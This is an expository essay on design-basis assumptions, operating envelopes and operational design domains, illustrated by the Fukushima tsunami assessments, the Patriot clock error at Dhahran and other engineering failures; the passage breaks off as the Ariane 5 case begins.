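# Design-basis assumptions about the operating environment, and how deployment breaks them

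## What a design basis is and why safety claims depend on it

A design basis is the set of conditions and events that engineers design a system to withstand and can show that it withstands. The term comes from nuclear engineering, but the idea applies to anything people build. For example, a small road bridge might have a 10-tonne vehicle limit. The engineers who rated it calculated that the deck would hold, assuming certain loads and a certain condition of the steel. Their calculation covers a 7-tonne van but not a 14-tonne lorry, although the lorry may well get across because engineers normally leave a margin. Reactors, aircraft, driverless cars and language models all have limits of this sort, and some serious accidents have happened when someone used equipment beyond its limits, even though it was working as its makers intended.

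### The conditional form of a safety claim

Write $E$ for the set of environments that the engineers assumed, and $S$ for the safety property they want, such as "the deck does not collapse". The safety claim is then a conditional:

$$e \in E \;\Rightarrow\; S(e)$$

The system keeps the property whenever the actual environment $e$ is one of the assumed ones. The environment here includes the weather, the load, the operating hours, the incoming data, the operators and anyone who wants to do harm. An envelope assumption is a single claim about any of these that the safety argument relies on.

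If $e$ lies outside $E$, the conditional may still be true, but it implies nothing about $S$. We lose the reason for believing the system safe, though this doesn't prove that the system will fail. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, one of its sister ships had sailed to the same port with its bow doors open and arrived without incident (Leveson, 2011, *Engineering a Safer World*). The accident investigators thought that a slower ship in deeper water might have given people on the car deck time to notice the open doors and close them. The sister ship's safe arrival was weak evidence that sailing with open doors was safe.

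Occasionally someone can write $E$ down exactly. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe certificates of robustness for machine-learning models, which take the form

$$\forall \delta,\quad \|\delta\| < c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

Here $x$ is one particular input, $\delta$ is a disturbance added to it, and $f$ is the model. The set $E$ is everything within distance $c$ of $x$, and $S$ is the property that the answer stays the same. A disturbance larger than $c$ may change the answer. The certificate also doesn't establish that the original answer was correct.

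Safety can fall gradually or abruptly once a limit is passed. An overloaded beam may sag a little more with each added tonne. Water one centimetre below the top of a sea wall causes no flooding, but water a few centimetres above it can flood the machinery behind. Engineers call this a cliff edge, a point where a small step past a limit causes a large loss of safety.

This can happen without anything in the system breaking. Leveson gives the case of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say the brakes failed, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, so "failure" has no meaning until someone has stated or assumed those conditions. On the Mars Polar Lander, the legs and the onboard software both met their requirements,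 yet the engines shut off above the surface. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software treated those signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines.

If a system can detect changes in its surroundings, developers can claim more than that it is safe as long as its assumed conditions hold. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide to safety assurance, requires them to show that an automated vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A runtime monitor does the detecting by checking, during operation, whether the system is still inside its limits. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, calls the safe state a minimal risk condition,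 "a stable, stopped condition" such as a car parked on the shoulder. More generally, it is the safest state available to a system that cannot continue. A model that classifies images or answers questions has a simpler option, abstention, which means refusing to answer or act on a given input. The broader safety claim adds assumptions of its own, such as that a camera used to recognise fog still works in fog.

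### Design basis, operating envelope and operational design domain

Nuclear engineering, aviation and automated driving each have their own word for $E$, and the words do not mean quite the same thing.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the design basis accident in early reactor safety as part of a conservative and largely qualitative philosophy. Engineers postulated an accident and built the plant to cope with it. A related licensing term, the maximum credible accident, meant an accident whose consequences no other credible accident in the plant's lifetime would exceed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary now defines design basis as "the range of conditions and events taken explicitly into account" in the design, so that the facility withstands them without exceeding authorised limits.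 By this definition, an event that nobody thought of is outside the design basis, even if it is mild.

US regulation also uses the plural, "design bases", in a slightly different sense, to mean the functions that each part of a plant must perform and the values that designers chose as bounds for them. The phrase "outside the design basis" can therefore mean that conditions outside the plant exceeded the engineers' assumptions or that the plant itself fell short of them. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gives two examples of shortfalls in the plant. If a containment building turns out not to meet its design pressure, it is outside its design bases, because the safety analysis relies on that pressure. If the pipes of the backup feedwater system fall short of their design pressure, the system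 remains within its design bases unless an evaluation concludes that it could no longer remove the reactor's heat.

A US rule of March 2026 uses separate terms for assumed and actual site conditions. The eCFR's *§ 53.020 Definitions* defines "site parameters" as the postulated features of an assumed site, which go with a standard design, and "site characteristics" as the actual features of a real site. A later section of the rule requires safety-related equipment to withstand earthquakes, floods and other external hazards up to the design-basis level, so the safety claim depends on hazards staying within that level.

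In aircraft design, an envelope is a closed outline on a diagram of airspeed against load factor, which is the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. The outline marks the combinations that the structure has to bear. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.333 Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002), a large aircraft must meet its strength requirements at every combination "on and within the boundaries", and the same diagram is used to determine its structural operating limits. Separate maximums for airspeed and load factor would not be enough, because a hard pull on the controls that merely stalls the wing at low speed can overload it at high speed.

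SKYbrary's *Flight Envelope* (2025) uses the phrase "outside the envelope" for an aeroplane pushed past a published limit, for instance in a fast dive. Weather can also load an aircraft heavily without any action by the pilot. According to the textbook chapter *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, vertical gusts can impose loads that equal or exceed the largest within the standard envelope. Other fields use the term "operating envelope" more broadly, to mean the range of conditions in which the evidence for a system's safety or performance holds.

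The operational design domain, or ODD, is a written description of the conditions in which an automated function is designed to work. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the term largely replaced "driving mode", which the 2014 edition had used. SAE International's 2021 edition gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another example shows that the boundary can be flexible. A highway feature needs visible lane lines, but it can use its map and the car ahead to continue through a short stretch where they have faded. If the lines vanish for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

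The term has since spread to aviation and rail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes an almost identical definition from the European aviation safety agency, with a machine-learning component in place of the driving system. For rail, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a 2025 German specification and give the example of a model meant to detect defects in photographs of welds. Its ODD consists of a range of brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a displacement of up to 5 millimetres.

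The three differ in practice in who can keep the system inside its limits. A reactor cannot avoid an earthquake, so its design basis has to cover rare extremes. A pilot can slow down to stay within the aircraft's limits. An automated car can refuse to set off in fog, or pull over when fog arrives, so its ODD can be quite narrow, provided the car detects the fog.

### Defect or use outside the envelope

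If a system loses $S$ while $e$ is inside $E$, the conditional was false and the system has a defect. If $e$ was outside $E$, the conditional may still be true, and the fault lies in the use or with whoever allowed it. The difference affects who pays and whether the remedy is a repair or a restriction. But an accident alone shows only that the conditional was false, that $e$ was outside $E$, or both. To determine which, investigators need to know both the actual conditions and those the designers assumed, and the record of the assumptions is often poor. This is true even in the nuclear industry, where regulation requires such a record. The NRC's draft *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* states that the regulator's own staff had applied the definition of design bases inconsistently. It also describes inspections in the mid-1980s that found some plants had not adequately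 maintained their design basis information.

Whether a failure counts as a design defect or as an event outside the design basis can also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Unfolding the legs was a routine part of the Mars lander's mission, so for the lander as a whole, the loss was a design defect. For the landing software alone, a leg signal without a touchdown fell outside the specification's assumptions. Both descriptions are correct, and a contractor and a customer would probably choose different ones.

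The definition of failure can decide in advance whether an incident counts as one. SAE International excludes from "system failure" the momentary lapses of a driver-support feature that come from "inherent design limitations". Under this definition, a lane-keeping feature that briefly loses the lane because of such a limitation has not failed, and the driver is expected to cope. A driver who ended up in a ditch might well call it a defect, and with some reason, because a maker can define $E$ so narrowly that ordinary use falls outside it. Brakes that worked only on dry roads would be bad brakes even if the manual excluded wet roads. At the other extreme, *Road Vehicles*, the international standard for describing ODDs, treats the domain of a fully automated (level 5) vehicle as unlimited, so its maker could not excuse a failure by saying that the conditions were outside the domain.

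### Six kinds of envelope assumption

Sorting the assumptions by subject helps, because people check different kinds in different ways. Most of the examples below come from TCAS II, the equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Leveson describes its written assumptions at length.

- *Physical conditions.* These include temperature, terrain, tides and speeds. The TCAS designers assumed that airliners fly at up to 600 knots, and so required protection for two aircraft closing at up to 1,200.
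- *Duration and load.* How long will the system run, and how much will it have to handle? TCAS had to work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Running time caught out the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in 1991, whose timing error grew with every hour of operation.
- *Inputs and data.* TCAS needs the altitude of the other aircraft to within 100 feet. The weld model needs photographs of a certain brightness.
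- *Users and their behaviour.* Once the danger has passed, the pilot has to return promptly to the assigned flight path. Assumptions about people are prone to practical drift, the slow movement of everyday working practice away from the written procedure.
- *Adversaries.* TCAS relies on the other aircraft not making an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape, which is reasonable if its pilot also wants to avoid a collision. Nuclear security has a "design basis threat" for attackers. Machine learning has the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, to make a model go wrong.
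- *Connected systems.* All aircraft must carry working transponders, the devices that report their identity and altitude, or TCAS cannot see them. The signals from the Mars lander's legs belong here as well.

Some assumptions fit under two headings, and the sorting need not be strict.

### Distribution shift

With a machine-learning model, much of $E$ exists only as data. Developers train and test the model on examples, and the test score is evidence of how it will perform on cases drawn from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. An individual input unlike those in training or testing is called out-of-distribution.

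Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the true outcome. For a model that flags pneumonia in chest X-rays, the shift can take three forms.

The input distribution $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, the hospital might buy a new scanner or start to see older patients.

The outcome rates $P(y)$ change, while ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. Suppose the model catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 are ill, it raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. In a clinic where only 20 in 1,000 are ill, the same model raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 16% of its alarms are right.

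The relation between $x$ and $y$ changes, so the same $x$ now goes with a different $y$. A new disease might produce shadows that used to mean pneumonia. This kind of change is hard to detect because the images can look the same as before, and only the later diagnoses reveal it.

Dario and colleagues draw a different distinction, between covariate shift, a change in the look of the input such as lighting or weather, and semantic shift, a change in its content such as a new class of object. They also warn against assuming that a model is safe on inputs from its training distribution, since it can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on some unfamiliar ones. They therefore use a separate term, out of model scope, for inputs on which the model cannot perform acceptably, whether or not those inputs come from the training distribution. For a learned model, then, the conditional is usually a claim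 about the rate of success across $E$, with no guarantee for each case.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer breaks this top claim into smaller claims until test results, calculations or operating records can support each one. York's three requirements for an automated vehicle would suit the first layer of smaller claims. Because the environment is part of the top claim, a vehicle that moves to a new city needs a new argument, even if the vehicle and its test results are the same.

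Leveson urges engineers to record each assumption next to the requirement that depends on it, with links to the relevant part of the hazard analysis. Otherwise the numbers tend to become "gospel", and everyone is afraid to change them. The traffic figure for TCAS had such a note. Its designers expected density to reach that level by 1990 and go no higher for the next 20 years, so the assumption covered the period only until about 2010. An engineer who finds the note can compare the figure with the traffic around a busy airport today and see which parts of the analysis to reopen if traffic now exceeds it.

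## How designers choose the limits

The traffic limit for TCAS came from a forecast of air traffic. Nobody can forecast earthquakes and floods that way, and Ford notes in a paper on nuclear hazards that a site's operator has very little control over their timing or severity. Nuclear engineers therefore follow a routine for deciding how severe an event a plant must survive.

### The nuclear method

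Engineers begin by listing the hazards. *Guidance on Safety Reference Levels of Issue TU* (2020), from Western Europe's association of nuclear regulators (WENRA), calls for a list of every external hazard that might affect the site, including related ones such as an earthquake and the tsunami it sets off. Engineers then drop the hazards that could not matter there, such as a tsunami far inland.

Next they choose a severity. In the 1960s and 1970s the usual method was to take the worst event on record and assume something worse. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, engineers compensated for the short record by raising the largest magnitude recorded in the region and assuming that the earthquake would strike as close to the site as possible. The alternative is to choose a return period $T$, the average time between events at least that severe. In the 1990s, researchers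 estimated return periods for design earthquakes chosen by the older method and got values from 1,000 to 100,000 years, with a median of 10,000. WENRA now requires design basis events with a probability of one in 10,000 per year, according to Umweltbundesamt, Austria's environment agency, which criticises France for setting its design earthquake by the older kind of method.

Suppose that the chance of the event is $1/T$ every year and that the years are independent. A plant then escapes it for $n$ years with probability $(1-1/T)^n$, and meets it at least once with probability

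$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)^n$$

Over 40 years this comes to 33% for $T=100$, 3.9% for $T=1{,}000$ and 0.4% for $T=10{,}000$. The last figure is low for a single plant, but across 100 plants with independent floods, the chance that at least one has its 10,000-year flood within 40 years is again 33%, because $n$ is effectively 4,000.

The formula also shows why historical records are a poor guide to rare events. A 400-year record has only a 3.9% chance of containing a 10,000-year event. An engineer who finds none has learned very little about such events and has to turn to geology, simulation or similar places elsewhere.

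The third step is to convert the magnitude or return period into a load that a structure can be designed to resist. For an earthquake, engineers calculate the acceleration at the base of each building. For a tsunami, they add the wave to the tide and any storm waves, and allow for the ground sinking in the earthquake.

Designers then add margin. European utilities check that a plant would cope with 1.4 times its design earthquake, and the NRC asks for high confidence that it would cope with 1.67 times. For floods, many countries prefer to put everything important to safety on ground above the design water level. A sea wall is the second choice because it needs inspection and maintenance, and its protection fails abruptly once water rises above the top.

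Finally, engineers look beyond the limit for cliff edges, where safety drops disproportionately. WENRA asks them to assess events worse than the design basis and make reasonably practicable improvements so that any cliff edge lies well away from the limit. World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima* reports that, after the Fukushima accident, WENRA introduced "design extension conditions", a category of extreme events beyond the design basis that a plant should still withstand without releasing radioactivity. WENRA's routine ends with a periodic review of the hazards.

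### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stands on Japan's Pacific coast, where the natural ground was 30 to 35 metres above a local datum near sea level. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) dug away more than 20 metres of it and built Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres. TEPCO wanted firm rock under the reactors, but IAEA investigators concluded that its main reason was the running cost of pumping cooling water up from the sea. The seawater pumps were lower, at 4 metres.

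TEPCO set its design tsunami at 3.122 metres, the highest water level that the 1960 Chilean tsunami had produced at Onahama Port, 50 kilometres south of the site. The company added no margin for the short historical record, although the earthquake data for the site went back only to 1611. Higher estimates followed over the next four decades.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height (m) | Change to the plant |
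|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1960 tsunami as observed at Onahama | 3.1 | Original design basis |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Trial: large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | up to 15.7 | None |
| 2008 | Trial: the earthquake of the year 869 | up to 9.2 | None |
| 2009 | Standard method, newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 | Raised seawater pumps |
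| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 near the shore, up to 15.5 on site | |

The standard method, from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, prescribed the earthquake sources a utility had to consider. None lay in the ocean trench directly off Fukushima, because nobody had a record of a large earthquake there. TEPCO ran 145 simulations in 2002, varying details such as the position and angle of the faults. They covered the uncertainty about known sources quite thoroughly but left out the possibility of a new one.

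In 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said instead that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In spring 2008 TEPCO modelled this by placing the 1896 earthquake, which had struck more than 100 kilometres to the north, off Fukushima. In the calculation, the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

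In 2006 TEPCO also tried a probabilistic method, which put the annual chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million, though the company did not treat this as the real frequency. If the estimate had been right, the chance of such a wave in the next five years would have been at most one in 20,000. One came within that time, and a wrong estimate is a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

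On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured about 500 kilometres of the plate boundary. The ground at the plant sank by about 0.66 metres, and a tsunami then flooded the area around Units 1 to 4 to a depth of 1.5 to 5.5 metres, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*. The flood disabled the seawater pumps that removed the reactors' heat and every source of AC power on the site except one diesel generator at Unit 6, and the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

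The same earthquake also exceeded the plant's seismic limits. At Unit 5, instruments recorded an east–west acceleration of 548 centimetres per second squared, against 255 in the original design and 452 in a 2008 revision. The shaking cut the power lines to the site, but the IAEA's Director General found no sign that it had done notable damage to safety equipment. Japanese engineers had designed conservatively against earthquakes, which gave the plant margin beyond its seismic limits. Its flood protection had no comparable margin, and the consequences of a flood would become abruptly worse once the water reached ground level.

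### Why the new estimates did not change the plant

TEPCO acted on the estimates from the standard method and took no interim measures in response to the trial calculations. IAEA investigators list its reasons. No magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, other utilities used the same standard, and neither the prefectures nor the government's disaster council had assumed an earthquake source there. Japanese seismologists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench credible, and the earthquake of 869, in TEPCO's view, needed more study.

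TEPCO calls the 2008 calculation hypothetical, partly because the standard method included no tsunami source in the trench off Fukushima. This reasoning is circular, since the calculation was meant to find out what would happen if there were such a source. In June 2009 the company asked the civil engineers' society to work out a suitable model, and the society was still working on it when the tsunami came.

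The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew about TEPCO's reassessments but didn't press the matter. TEPCO had made them voluntarily and never formally submitted them, so the agency neither approved nor rejected them. According to Japanese reports from before the accident, the agency had no authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant. It had asked utilities in 2006 to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but the tsunami part of that work was not due until 2016. The design tsunami in the licence was still 3.122 metres on the day of the accident.

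In TEPCO's defence, the evidence before 2011 was mixed. In the trial based on the earthquake of 869, no water reached the main site, and when the company drilled for traces of that tsunami, it found them north of the plant but not to the south. TEPCO also points out that the 2011 earthquake was much larger than either trial had assumed. But the company didn't need to settle the seismology before protecting its diesel generators from water. Both trials gave levels well above the 6.1 metres for which it had prepared the pumps, and protecting the generators unnecessarily would have done far less harm than wrongly leaving them exposed. International House of Japan (2026) cites a 2014 report by the US National Academy of Sciences' research council that named a weak safety culture as an important contributing factor.

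Two neighbouring plants had more protection, and both shut down safely in 2011. Tokai Daini's operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new estimate from the prefecture in 2007. Onagawa's 1970 permit had assumed a tsunami of only 2 to 3 metres, which was no better than Fukushima's first assumption. The height of the ground protected Onagawa, because its main buildings stood at 14.8 metres and the wave reached 13.8.

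### The design basis threat

Attackers, unlike tsunamis, can adapt to a plant's defenses, for example by bringing a longer ladder to a higher wall. Nuclear security therefore has a separate counterpart to the design basis event, called the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a facility must be able to withstand. The design basis threat entered the IAEA's recommendations in 1999.

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* sets out five tasks for writing one:

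1. Officials go through the national threat assessment and pick out adversaries with the motive, intention or ability to cause serious harm.
2. They group these into types and describe each type's numbers, weapons, skills and possible help from insiders. The description should be a combination that could really occur together, and simply adding up the worst features of every group would not give one.
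3. They adjust the description for policy. Caution tends to raise the assumed abilities, and cost may lower them.
4. They tailor it to the site, its location and its layout.
5. They consult the other bodies concerned and settle the text.

The guide warns against leaving out an adversary just because the existing fences and guards would stop them. An operator might later remove those fences because nothing in the design basis threat required them. Attackers above a certain level of capability fall outside the design basis threat, and the state is mainly responsible for stopping them. That level is set partly by cost and by what a private operator can reasonably do.

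No return period appears in any of this. Against a natural hazard, the designer needs the probability that $e$ falls outside $E$ to be small. An attacker chooses $e$. If $A$ is the set of attacks that a capable and well-informed adversary could mount, the designer needs

$$A \subseteq E$$

and a single attack in $A$ but outside $E$ may be enough, however improbable it would be if attacks came at random. If guards have trained to stop four intruders, a group that finds this out has a good reason to send six. An attack well within the limits would probably fail, and one far beyond them costs more people and equipment than the attackers need. The best place for them to look is just past the edge.

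The IAEA guide therefore says that states should protect the document as sensitive information. Secrecy offers limited protection, because the same guide lists reconnaissance and knowledge of a site's security measures among an adversary's possible abilities. The guide suggests reviewing the assessment every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an event anywhere changes the threat. Hostile users of a machine-learning model can often probe for its limits with much less effort, by sending it inputs and observing the outputs.

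### Envelopes that come from data

A machine-learning model has an envelope even if nobody chooses one, because its limits depend on the data the developers happened to have. If a hospital that treats only adults trains and tests a pneumonia model on its own X-rays, children are outside the envelope, although nobody decided that the model was unsuitable for them.

That boundary is hard to write down afterwards, because listing the lowest and highest value of each quantity in the data can admit combinations that were never recorded. For example, if an aircraft's records contain only slow flight near the ground and fast flight high up, the two ranges together also admit fast flight near the ground, for which there is no evidence. A convex hull, the tightest shape around the data points with no inward dents, removes some of these empty regions but keeps others.

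Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to derive an ODD that follows the data more closely. In their method, each record is a point $x_i$ whose coordinates are quantities such as altitude and speed.

1. Developers sort the records into those inside the intended domain and those known to lie outside it, and put some of the inside ones aside for later.
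2. They merge near-identical records, so that a condition does not count for more because the system met it often.
3. They place a smooth bump on each remaining inside point. It has height 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

   The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps that join up, and isolated points get narrow ones.

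4. They combine the bumps into a single score between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

   Where two bumps each have height 0.5, for instance, the score is 0.75.

5. They shrink the bumps nearest to any known outside record until the score there is below a set maximum.
6. They use the records put aside in step 1 to choose a threshold. A new condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold, and developers can set this so that at most, say, 10% of future inside cases fall below it.

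The main real-world test used early versions of two components of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. The true domain was known, so the researchers could compare it with the one their method recovered from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain were inside it. However, at the 10% setting the method recognised only 59% of the inside test points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

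These misses do not contradict the 10% setting, because its guarantee covers future cases drawn from the same source as the records, and half the test points came from across the domain and slightly beyond it. Like the claims in the previous section, the guarantee is conditional and has its own $E$.

In another test, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical component's domain. A convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region, while the new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it had examples of what to exclude. Errors on the cautious side are better for a system that can hand over or stop when it leaves its ODD, but a collision-avoidance system that didn't work in half of its proper domain wouldn't be much use.

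The chief limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method finds where the data are dense rather than where the system is safe. If pilots have often flown in a dangerous condition without incident, the method includes that condition in the ODD. The researchers did not test what happens when conditions change between development and use, or when records are mislabelled. They regard the result as one piece of evidence within a safety case.

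At Fukushima, limits based on the tide records of the 1960s would have correctly classed a 13-metre wave as out of range. But a reactor cannot move out of the way of a wave, so its designers have to reason about events that are missing from the data.

### When nobody can specify the domain

A more basic objection to asking for a learned model's envelope is that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully describe what the system will encounter. If someone could list everything a pedestrian might look like, a camera system could use the list and would hardly need to learn from examples.

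Christensen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that experts can often state the range of a single quantity, but that dependencies between quantities, such as those involving the weather, are sometimes almost impossible to define in advance. They propose deriving these dependencies from data and revising the boundary as more data come in. They still want experts to exclude conditions known to be unsafe, because the boundary may otherwise include unsafe regions that are absent from the data. They also concede that any ODD only approximates real conditions.

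Designers also define limits by where a system works because this is easier than describing everything it will see there. The ODD of the vehicle on the military base excludes night driving and motorways but doesn't specify what pedestrians look like, and the car can check every condition in it. Developers can sample real traffic within those conditions and make a claim about how often the system succeeds. However, an unusual pedestrian on the base in daylight is inside the ODD even if the model's training data included no one like them.

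Both answers work only if someone has picked the right quantities to describe. The aircraft data consisted of a few numbers that engineers already knew mattered for avoiding a collision. Checking altitude and speed against a boundary won't reveal a change in something nobody recorded, such as a new kind of drone in the same airspace. For a model that accepts any text a user types, it isn't clear which quantities to describe.

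## Systems reused in new settings or run for longer than planned

People tend to find new uses for equipment that works well, because reuse saves money and engineers have good reason to prefer a part with a long record over an untried one. But the designers chose the equipment's limits for its original use, and the people who reuse it may not know those limits. Investigators have described the results in detail for two systems, the US Army's Patriot air defence system and Europe's Ariane 5 rocket.

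### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. A Patriot unit called Alpha Battery was protecting the air base nearby, but it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the battery's computer ran. The computer had been running for more than 100 hours.

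The Patriot's designers planned for a war in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. They expected crews to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army generally put Patriots in permanent positions to defend airfields, ports and cities. Their targets were Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour.

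The Army knew about the difference in speed and modified the software six times during the conflict to account for it. But the running time grew without anyone deciding to extend it. A crew guarding an air base from one place has much less reason to switch the system off than a crew about to drive away.

The Patriot's computer tracks a missile by predicting its next position from its speed and the time of the last radar detection. The system then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a small region around the predicted position. A slight error in the prediction leaves the missile inside the gate but off-centre, while a shift of 50% or more puts the missile outside the gate, where the system cannot track it.

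### The clock calculation

The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, much as one third has none in decimals:

$$0.1 = 0.0001100110011\ldots_2$$

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was $0.1\,(1-2^{-20})$. Each count therefore lost

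$$0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-8} \text{ seconds}$$

In 100 hours the Patriot's clock made 3.6 million counts, and its timing error grew to about 0.34 seconds. GAO lists the resulting shift in the range gate.

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target lost) |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
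| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances don't quite match the speed GAO gives for a Scud. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies about 2,000 metres per second, but 3,750 miles per hour is about 1,680 metres per second, which would give a shift of about 575 metres. GAO does not explain the difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 20-hour limit, which is calculated by proportion. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after 8 hours, so the shift would reach 50% after $8 \times 50/20 = 20$ hours. By the same reasoning, Alpha Battery's gate had shifted by about 250%.

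Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, and if the computer shortens the recorded time of each pulse in the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. The computer would measure a one-second interval as about a millionth of a second too short, and a Scud moves less than two millimetres in that millionth of a second.

The answer lay in the changes made for the Gulf. Programmers adapting the software to ballistic missiles had added a more accurate way of converting the clock count into seconds. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a shortened time from an accurate one. If the pulses came at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, the computer calculated

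$$t_2 - t_1(1-\varepsilon) = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1$$

The extra term, $\varepsilon t_1$, grows with the time since the computer was last switched on and reaches 0.34 seconds after 100 hours.

GAO's account suggests that an old computer ran for longer than its arithmetic allowed. If Skeel is right, though, the original program could have run for 100 hours without losing a target to this error. In that case, the Army created the limit on running time when it adapted the program to a known departure from the design conditions, the speed of the targets.

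### Two weeks of warning

On 11 February, the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. Israeli commanders had attached portable data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had access to the recorders but chose not to use them, because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. A brief shutdown would have helped Alpha Battery, because rebooting, which took 60 to 90 seconds, set the clock back to zero.

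Officials at the project office thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still wrote a correction and included it in a software version released on 16 February. They did not use the data for the one-line calculation of how long a Patriot could run before it became ineffective.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, quotes the program office's explanation that it considered the change insignificant because nobody had seen related tracking problems before. The lack of earlier problems was weak evidence, since crews usually switched their computers off briefly after several hours and the fault took about 20 hours to make the system lose a target.

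On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said a software change was on its way. It did not specify how long was too long, so an operator who read the message would not have known when to reboot. Army officials later told GAO that they had presumed no one would run a battery long enough to make it fail, and so had seen no need for more detail. The Seattle Times had reported that operators received no alert, but GAO's later and fuller investigation found the message. Alpha Battery must have last restarted its computer at least 100 hours before the attack, on about the day of the warning or earlier.

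According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a campaign group, the corrected software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh on the 24th and Dhahran on the 26th, one day too late. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. That is a fair explanation for the software's delay, but an instruction to reboot every few hours needed no transport and could have gone out with the message of 21 February.

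With a correct clock, Alpha Battery would have had a chance to fire, but it might have missed, and the soldiers might still have died. Army investigators considered the software fault the most likely explanation for the failure but said nobody would ever know the exact reason. A second GAO report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence in only about 9% of engagements that a Patriot had destroyed its target. The true success rate may have been higher, but the Army had not collected the data needed to tell.

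### Ariane 5

The fault in Ariane 5 appeared on the rocket's first flight, so there was no such warning from earlier use. On 4 June 1996, the rocket lost its guidance about 30 seconds after lift-off, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket that was still flying successfully.

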